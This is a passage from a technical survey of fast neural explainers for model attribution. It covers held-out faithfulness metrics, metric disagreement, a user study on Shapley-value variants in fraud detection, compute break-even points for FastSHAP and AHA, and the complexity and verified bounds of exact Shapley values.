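An explainer that correctly identifies a watermark may still fail on other dependences. Identifying a single corner that decides the output is easier than dividing credit correctly between two features, such as a guarantor and a deposit. A second planted rule could test this by requiring two marks to appear together.

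### 5. Score with a metric that training did not use

An explainer trained on a metric can learn to exploit that metric's flaws. Suppose that a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.90 for "cat" and reacts badly to a black square in one corner, where there is only sky:

| | Filled with black | Filled with a blur |
|---|---|---|
| "Cat" after hiding the face | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| "Cat" after hiding the corner | 0.40 | 0.90 |

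An explainer trained on deletion with black squares will rank the corner of sky above the face, because covering the corner first makes the output fall further at the first step. This improves the explainer's score on the training metric but makes the explanation worse. Repeating the test with blur instead of black squares exposes the problem, because blurring the sky doesn't change the output.

Schinagl and colleagues trained AHA on the areas under the deletion and insertion curves. They warn that removing individual pixels could let the explainer exploit fine patterns that target weaknesses of the explained model. During training, they therefore removed larger regions of varying size and position and penalized isolated peaks in the scores.

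They also reported two metrics that AHA did not train on. Both multiply the image by the explanation, so that low-scoring pixels become darker. The first is the average percentage by which the predicted class's probability then drops, and the second is the share of images for which it rises. The results below are for one image classifier, ViT-B/16. TIS and ViT-CX are slower explainers that remove parts of the image and measure the effect, and MDA directly optimizes the deletion and insertion metrics for each image:

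| | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average drop, % (lower is better) | Probability rises, % of images (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 15.9 | 36.8 |
| AHA, three extra steps per image | 0.121 | 0.649 | 12.5 | 42.3 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 11.2 | 45.6 |
| ViT-CX | 0.175 | 0.571 | 12.5 | 43.5 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 48.7 | 13.3 |

With three extra steps, AHA does better than TIS on the two metrics AHA optimizes and worse on the two it doesn't. The difference is modest, and on a second classifier AHA also had the smallest average drop. MDA gives a clearer reason to test on more than one metric, because it matches single-pass AHA on insertion but has three times the average drop.

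The held-out metrics have flaws too. An explanation that gave every pixel the highest score would leave the image unchanged, so its drop would be zero even though it contains no information. These metrics also depend on the size of the scores, while deletion and insertion depend only on their order, so MDA may rank pixels well but scale their scores badly.

A held-out metric is most useful when it measures something different from the training objective and replaces missing features differently. Møller and colleagues scored Ra-NEM on the smallest share of the image they had to remove before the predicted class changed. For the ResNet-50 classifier, they had to remove 17% with Ra-NEM, compared with 24% with RISE. But they removed pixels by setting them to zero, which was one of the three replacements used in Ra-NEM's training, so this is only a partial check. Guo and colleagues derived DeepFaith's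 objective from the same ten metrics they used to evaluate it, so none of the ten was held out. A developer should choose the held-out metric before training and not use it to select settings, because repeated selection turns it into a training metric.

### When the metrics disagree

A developer who uses several faithfulness metrics will often get conflicting results. Sarpong and Commey cite Tomsett and colleagues, who found that popular metrics correlate only weakly and that the best method on one is often the worst on another. They recommend using several metrics and reporting where the results disagree.

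Faithfulness metrics can also disagree on explanations in words. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two such metrics to language models' explanations of their answers to commonsense questions. On average across four models, the metrics gave opposite results for 48% of the explanations, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses. The rate ranged from 36% for Mistral-7B to 54% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

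Some of this disagreement is measurement error, but some would remain with perfect measurements, as the two loan rankings show. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that any two of three common criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. The criteria are: whether the selected features are enough to preserve the output, whether removing them lowers it, and how accurately the scores predict the effect of a change. The paper argues that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't settle which criterion to use, so a developer has to justify the choice by the explanation's purpose. For example, US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. The paper examines one bank's procedure for choosing those reasons and finds that the legal setting supports some of the bank's choices but leaves others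 unresolved.

For the loan applicant with both a guarantor and a deposit, a short list of reasons that justify the approval should include income and only one of the two, but an auditor who wants to know everything the model relied on needs to see both.

### An audit with human users

None of these tests measures whether explanations help the people who use them. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, studied this with explainer networks for eight versions of the Shapley value, which differ in how they fill in absent features. Most of the researchers work at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. They used the same amortized method for every version so that differences in speed or software would not distort the comparison.

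The study covered five datasets on health, credit, income and card fraud. Its 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases in total. For each case they saw the model's risk score and, except in a control condition, a chart of the four most influential features with short written reasons. They then decided whether the case was risky, rated their confidence, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing.

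In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means higher odds of a better rating. For clarity the comparison is with the average explanation, and for confidence it is with no explanation:

| Values for absent features | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Top feature matches reference (%) | Clarity, odds ratio | Confidence, odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.11 | 0.88 | 90 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
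| Average | 0.19 | 0.83 | 83 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniformly random | 0.15 | 0.76 | 86 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Marginal rule | 0.16 | 0.75 | 80 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Marginal rule, each feature drawn separately | 0.16 | 0.75 | 82 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional rule | 0.16 | 0.77 | 63 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| From a similar case with a different outcome | 0.20 | 0.77 | 53 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| From cases with a chosen range of outputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 90 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

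Participants found the two versions with the best deletion and insertion scores the most confusing. The clearest version tied for the lowest insertion score. When Oliveira e Silva and colleagues analyzed individual cases, none of the usual metrics was positively associated with clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence, although researchers often assume that short explanations are easier to use.

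No version reliably improved participants' accuracy, but several increased their confidence. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, in which people trust a system more than they should. But the accuracy estimates are imprecise. The odds ratio for the clearest version is 1.19 with a standard error of 0.23, which is compatible with a sizeable benefit or a small harm.

The findings for two of the eight versions also depend on how accurate the networks were. Under the conditional rule, the network's top feature differed from the reference in 37% of cases, and for the version based on a similar case with a different outcome, it differed in 47%. These two versions also raised confidence most, so participants may have been reacting to the networks' errors as well as to the definitions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues write that amortization was accurate enough for the differences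 to come from the definitions themselves, which is plausible for the other six versions.

The deletion metric in the audit also has an unusual weakness, because it measures how uncertain the model becomes as features are removed. If removing a feature moves the probability of fraud from 95% to 5%, the decision reverses, but the model is exactly as certain as before, so the metric records no change.

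Clarity and confidence are closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, so the audit does not show that deletion and insertion fail to measure faithfulness. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recommend keeping such metrics for debugging, and separately testing whether explanations help users. That test should compare users' accuracy with and without explanations, particularly on cases the model gets wrong, where greater confidence does the most harm.

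## What fast explanations cost in total

An explainer network takes milliseconds per explanation, but a developer also has to train it, check it, recompute the explanations that look doubtful, and repeat most of this whenever the explained model changes. The simplest calculation counts only the training. Training has paid for itself after

N = training time / (time per slow explanation − time per fast explanation)

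explanations. If training takes 10 hours and each fast explanation saves 36 seconds, N is 1,000.

### FastSHAP's break-even points

In 2021, Jethani and colleagues timed FastSHAP and several slower methods on 1,000 images, using eight processor cores and one NVIDIA V100, a graphics processor (GPU) from 2017. FastSHAP's training time covers both the surrogate and the explainer network. KernelSHAP-S trains only a surrogate, and its training time suggests that the surrogate accounts for about half of FastSHAP's, or 362 of 694 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 73 of 146 on Imagenette. These figures don't include the time spent trying out settings.

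The break-even points below follow from the published times. For KernelSHAP-S, they include only the explainer's training time, because both methods need the surrogate. DeepSHAP is a faster approximation of Shapley values for neural networks.

| | CIFAR-10: minutes per 1,000 images | CIFAR-10: break-even (images) | Imagenette: minutes per 1,000 images | Imagenette: break-even (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
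| FastSHAP | 0.04, after 693.57 of training | – | 0.04, after 146.49 of training | – |
| KernelSHAP | 453.69 | 1,530 | 1,089.50 | 134 |
| KernelSHAP-S | 460.10 | 720 | 586.12 | 125 |
| DeepSHAP | 5.39 | 130,000 | 6.01 | 25,000 |
| IntGrad | 0.91 | 800,000 | 0.92 | 170,000 |
| GradCAM | 0.38 | 2 million | 0.30 | 560,000 |

KernelSHAP takes 0.454 minutes (27 seconds) per CIFAR-10 image, so FastSHAP's 693.57 minutes of training equal the time KernelSHAP needs for about 1,530 images. FastSHAP saves only 0.34 minutes per thousand images compared with GradCAM, so it would have to explain about two million images to make up for its training time. GradCAM doesn't estimate Shapley values, but it roughly tied with FastSHAP on Imagenette when the top-ranked regions were removed. Someone who only wants to find those regions would have little reason to train an explainer.

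Much of the difference between the two datasets comes from training set size rather than the images themselves. CIFAR-10 has about five times as many training images, and training took nearly five times as long. Training on fewer images might lower the break-even point, since FastSHAP still beat most other methods with a quarter of the Imagenette data. KernelSHAP took 2.4 times as long on Imagenette as on CIFAR-10, which is puzzling because both datasets use the same kind of network, the same image size and the same 196 regions. If KernelSHAP had run as fast on Imagenette as it did on CIFAR-10, the break-even point on Imagenette would be about 320 images instead of 134.

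The formula also assumes that both explanations are equally good. If KernelSHAP needed four times as many samples to match FastSHAP, the break-even point on CIFAR-10 would fall to about 380 images.

Sometimes the total doesn't matter because each explanation has a time limit. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues point out that production risk systems must respond within milliseconds. A bank that must explain a blocked payment immediately can't wait 27 seconds, even if it explains only a hundred payments a year.

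### Newer measurements

In 2026, Schinagl and colleagues published break-even points for AHA, their explainer network for image classifiers. Training AHA for the ViT-B/16 classifier took about 4.5 hours on four RTX 6000 GPUs. A shorter training run, which removed image regions in 8 steps instead of 16, took about two hours and produced an explainer that was only slightly less accurate.

| Images needed to break even with | 4.5 hours of training | 4.5 hours, plus three extra steps per image | 2 hours of training |
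|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-CX | 19,190 | 51,760 | 8,530 |
| TIS | 14,070 | 26,130 | 6,250 |
| MDA | 1,190 | 1,240 | 530 |

The three extra steps use up nearly half the time saved relative to TIS and more than 60% of that saved relative to ViT-CX. If the slower methods ran on a single GPU, counting GPU-hours instead of hours would multiply all of these numbers by four.

OperatorSHAP explains models of physical fields. Stiller and colleagues found that KernelSHAP took about 950 times as long as OperatorSHAP to reach the same accuracy on a model of shallow water, and about 3,600 times as long on a model of chemical reactions. But on some equations IntGrad was as accurate as OperatorSHAP at a comparable speed, so training an explainer for them may never save time overall.

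### What MATE adds to training

MATE has no explainer network to train, but it slows down training of the explained model. Spinelli and colleagues report no running times, so the overhead has to be estimated from the number of steps.

An ordinary update takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. MATE first fits a mask, which takes K of each, and then adapts the model, which takes T of each. The outer update takes one more of each and must also differentiate through the T adaptation steps. Those steps already contain gradients, so this requires second derivatives, which cost roughly another forward and backward pass per step. The total is about

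2K + 4T + 2 passes

With K = 30 and T = 3, this comes to 74 passes instead of 2, or 37 times as many. Fitting the mask takes 60 of them. MATE treats the finished mask as fixed, and differentiating through the mask fitting would require even more computation.

The actual slowdown should be smaller, because all but two of the passes cover only the part of the graph around one node. If that part were a tenth of the graph and time were proportional to size, an update would take about 4.6 times as long as usual. But small graphs leave much of a GPU idle, and the steps must run one after another, so the slowdown probably lies between these two figures. Tuning also adds passes, because Spinelli and colleagues chose T from four values for each dataset. Training once with each value takes about 160 times as many passes as one ordinary run.

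GNNExplainer still has to fit a mask for every prediction when the model is trained with MATE. Its loss starts lower on a MATE-trained model, so it might be able to stop earlier, but Spinelli and colleagues did not test this. Unlike an approach that uses an explainer network, MATE has no separate network that goes out of date when the model changes, although every retraining with MATE requires the extra training computation again.

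### Recomputing only the doubtful explanations

In *Selective Explanations*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon propose two ways to find the inputs whose fast explanations are likely to be poor.

The first, *deep uncertainty*, trains the explainer network many times (20 in the experiments) with different random seeds and measures how much the scores vary for each input. With FastSHAP on CIFAR-10, training 20 explainers would take about 110 hours, even if they all shared one surrogate. The method also misses errors shared by all the networks, such as those caused by biased labels.

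The second, *learned uncertainty*, trains a small network to predict the squared distance between the fast explanation and a slow one. It takes much less computation, but the slow explanations used in training are noisy, so the predicted distance can be large because the slow method is unreliable on that input, rather than the fast one.

The developer then chooses what share of inputs to recompute. For these, the final explanation is a mixture:

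λ · fast explanation + (1 − λ) · slow explanation

Suppose the fast explanation has an average squared error of 4, the slow one has an error of 1, and the errors are unrelated. The best weight λ on the fast explanation is 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2, and the mixture's error is 0.2² · 4 + 0.8² · 1 = 0.8, which is lower than either error. The true errors are unknown, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues group inputs by predicted uncertainty and choose the λ for each group that brings the mixture closest to a second slow explanation.

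They tested the method on two tabular datasets and two text classifiers, with fast explainers trained on noisy labels (stochastic amortization). When they kept only the half of the explanations that looked most reliable, the average error fell on all four datasets. The last column is calculated from the other two:

| Data | Error, all explanations | Error, more reliable half | Error, other half |
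|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| News articles | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.039 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Toxic text | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.057 |

On the census data and the toxic text, the doubtful half had about eight times the error of the other half, so recomputing that half should help a great deal. On the news data, the doubtful half had only 1.6 times the error, so choosing which inputs to recompute matters less.

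The first explanations to be recomputed bring the largest gains. On Yelp, recomputing 20% of the explanations raised their average rank correlation with the reference from 0.2 to more than 0.3. With 60% recomputed, removing the top-ranked words lowered the classifier's accuracy almost as much as removing those ranked highest by the reference explanations, at least for the top 30% of words. Part of the gain may be due to a weak starting point, since the fast explainer for text was only a linear function of the classifier's word vectors, trained on 2,000 texts. The larger explainer that Yang and colleagues trained on Yelp reached a correlation of 0.61, though with a different reference.

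A slow explanation can be less accurate than a fast one. On the news data and the toxic text, the slow method that Monteiro Paes and colleagues used was less accurate on average than the explainer network, so replacing the network's doubtful explanations with slow ones increased the error, while mixing the two reduced it.

### A budget for 100,000 explanations

If a developer uses a slow method to recompute a share r of the fast explanations, and each slow explanation takes n runs of the explained model, the average is 1 + r · n runs per input, counting a fast explanation as one run. KernelSHAP's default for 196 regions is 2,440 samples, so recomputing 10% of the explanations gives an average of 245 runs. For 100,000 inputs, that is 24.5 million runs, compared with 244 million using KernelSHAP for all of them.

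The total computing time also includes setting up and checking the explainer. The estimate below uses the CIFAR-10 times and assumes that KernelSHAP's running time is proportional to the number of samples. For learned uncertainty, it uses the same amounts of data as *Selective Explanations*: 2,000 slow explanations to train the predictor, and two for each of 1,000 inputs to choose λ.

| | Minutes | Repeated when the model changes? |
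|---|---|---|
| Training the surrogate and explainer | 694 | Yes |
| 100 reference explanations, 100,000 samples each | 1,859 | Yes |
| 4,000 slow explanations for learned uncertainty | 1,815 | Yes |
| 100,000 fast explanations | 4 | No |
| Recomputing 10,000 explanations | 4,537 | No |
| Total | 8,909 | |

KernelSHAP alone would take 45,369 minutes, or about 31 days, so the explainer network reduces the time by four fifths. Training the networks takes only 8% of the total time, and the fast explanations take almost none.

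How long checking takes depends heavily on how exact the references are. The explainer that Covert and colleagues trained was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 20,000 samples, so the references need clearly more samples than that to reveal its errors. With a million samples, the number they used, 100 references would take about 18,600 minutes, 27 times as long as training. Some checking is hard to avoid. *GRALIS* (2026), which presents an explainer that needs no training, describes the error of trained explainers as opaque. Its own method certifies a limit on how far the scores are from adding up to the required total, but scores can have the right total and still be wrong.

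Recomputation could also take longer than the table shows. If 2,440 samples are too few to improve a doubtful explanation, using 20,000 would raise that row to about 37,200 minutes. Explaining everything with 20,000 samples would also take eight times as long as with 2,440, so the explainer network would still take much less time at that level of accuracy.

Each model update also adds 4,368 minutes. An explanation saves about 0.41 minutes on average, allowing for the 10% that are recomputed, so the developer needs about 10,700 explanations between updates to make up that time, seven times the 1,530 from the simple formula. If the 100,000 explanations were spread over ten versions of the model, KernelSHAP would take slightly less time overall. Starting from the old explainer's weights might save time, but the new explainer would still need checking.

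### Why exact Shapley values remain hard

Computing exact Shapley values for neural networks is *#P-hard*, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are each easy to check. Computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm exists for #P-hard problems, so better software probably won't make the exact computation fast.

A fast method for computing exact Shapley values would also be a fast way to count the inputs for which a model outputs 1, because the values for any input add up to the model's output minus its average output. Suppose a model has 20 yes-or-no features and outputs 1 or 0, and let each absent feature be yes half of the time. The average is then over all 1,048,576 combinations of features. If the output for one input is 1 and its Shapley values add up to 0.75, the average is 0.25, so the model outputs 1 for exactly 262,144 combinations.

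*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) uses this argument to prove that the problem is #P-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and binary values. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves that the single-reference, marginal and conditional rules all make the problem intractable for a range of neural networks and for tree-ensemble classifiers such as random forests. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) shows that even approximation is hard in some cases.

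Sampling avoids this by accepting a small absolute error. If a model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, averaging a feature's contribution over 10,000 random orders gives a standard error of at most 0.01, however many features there are. That is accurate enough for most explanations but not for exact counting, which with 100 features would require an error smaller than one part in 10³⁰.

Amortization is consistent with the hardness results. The theorem that FastSHAP's best possible network outputs exact Shapley values assumes perfect training, and it doesn't limit how long that training takes. If a short training run always produced an exact explainer, training and then running it would be a fast way to count solutions. So for some models, either training takes impractically long or errors remain. Errors did remain in Jethani and colleagues' experiments, even with only 12 features.

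### What provable bounds cost

The hardness results concern the worst case, and a particular network can be much easier. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) uses this to compute guaranteed lower and upper bounds for each Shapley value. It uses techniques from *neural network verification*, which proves statements about a network's output for whole ranges of inputs at once.

It starts with all subsets of features in one group and calculates lower and upper limits on how much a feature can add to any of them. If the limits are too far apart, it splits the group by whether some other feature is present, and repeats. In the two-feature game from the start, the first limits for feature 1 might be 2 and 10. Splitting by feature 2 gives two groups, in which feature 1 adds exactly 4 and exactly 8. Each group has weight ½, so the Shapley value is 6. A linear model requires no splitting.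 Other networks may be linear or constant across large groups of subsets, in which case the method can finish without examining each subset.

Boetius and colleagues ran it on an L40S GPU with a limit of ten minutes per input. The table gives median times in seconds for networks trained on tabular data. "Within 10%" means that the true score is at most 10% of the network's output away from the middle of the range:

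| Data | Features | Checking every subset | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 20 | 9 | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| Cars | 25 | Out of memory | 81 | 213 | 316 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | Out of memory | 49 | 322 | Not finished |
| Sonar | 60 | Out of memory | 13 | Not finished | Not finished |

With up to about 20 features, checking every subset is faster than using Verified SHAP. Verified SHAP extends exact values to 25 features, and beyond that it gives only a range. For the sonar data, which has 60 features, the limits are plus or minus 10%. If the features shared the output equally, each would get 1.7% of it, so these limits would often leave even the sign of a score uncertain. On three other datasets with fewer than 60 features, the method produced no tight limits.

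The time needed to compute exact values depends on more than the number of features. Boetius and colleagues computed them in 34 seconds for a convolutional network that classifies images of handwritten digits. Each image was divided into 64 regions, which gives more than 10¹⁹ subsets, but the computation was fast because the network's output was constant across many of them. The type of network also affects the time. On data about mushrooms, exact values took 25 seconds for a network with the common ReLU activation function and 670 seconds for one with the smoother tanh function. None of these networks is comparable to the ResNet-50 image classifiers that FastSHAP explained.

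Verified SHAP takes 20 seconds to five minutes per input, which is too slow to replace an explainer network, but it could supply reference explanations for checking one. A hundred exact explanations for the car data would take about nine hours. A single run of KernelSHAP is faster but doesn't estimate its own error. Boetius and colleagues repeated KernelSHAP 100 times to measure its variation, using as many samples as fit in memory. On the car data, the 100 runs took 351 seconds, slightly longer than the exact computation. The tabular results use the marginal rule, so they can't be used directly to check a FastSHAP explainer trained with a surrogate, because that explainer follows the conditional rule.
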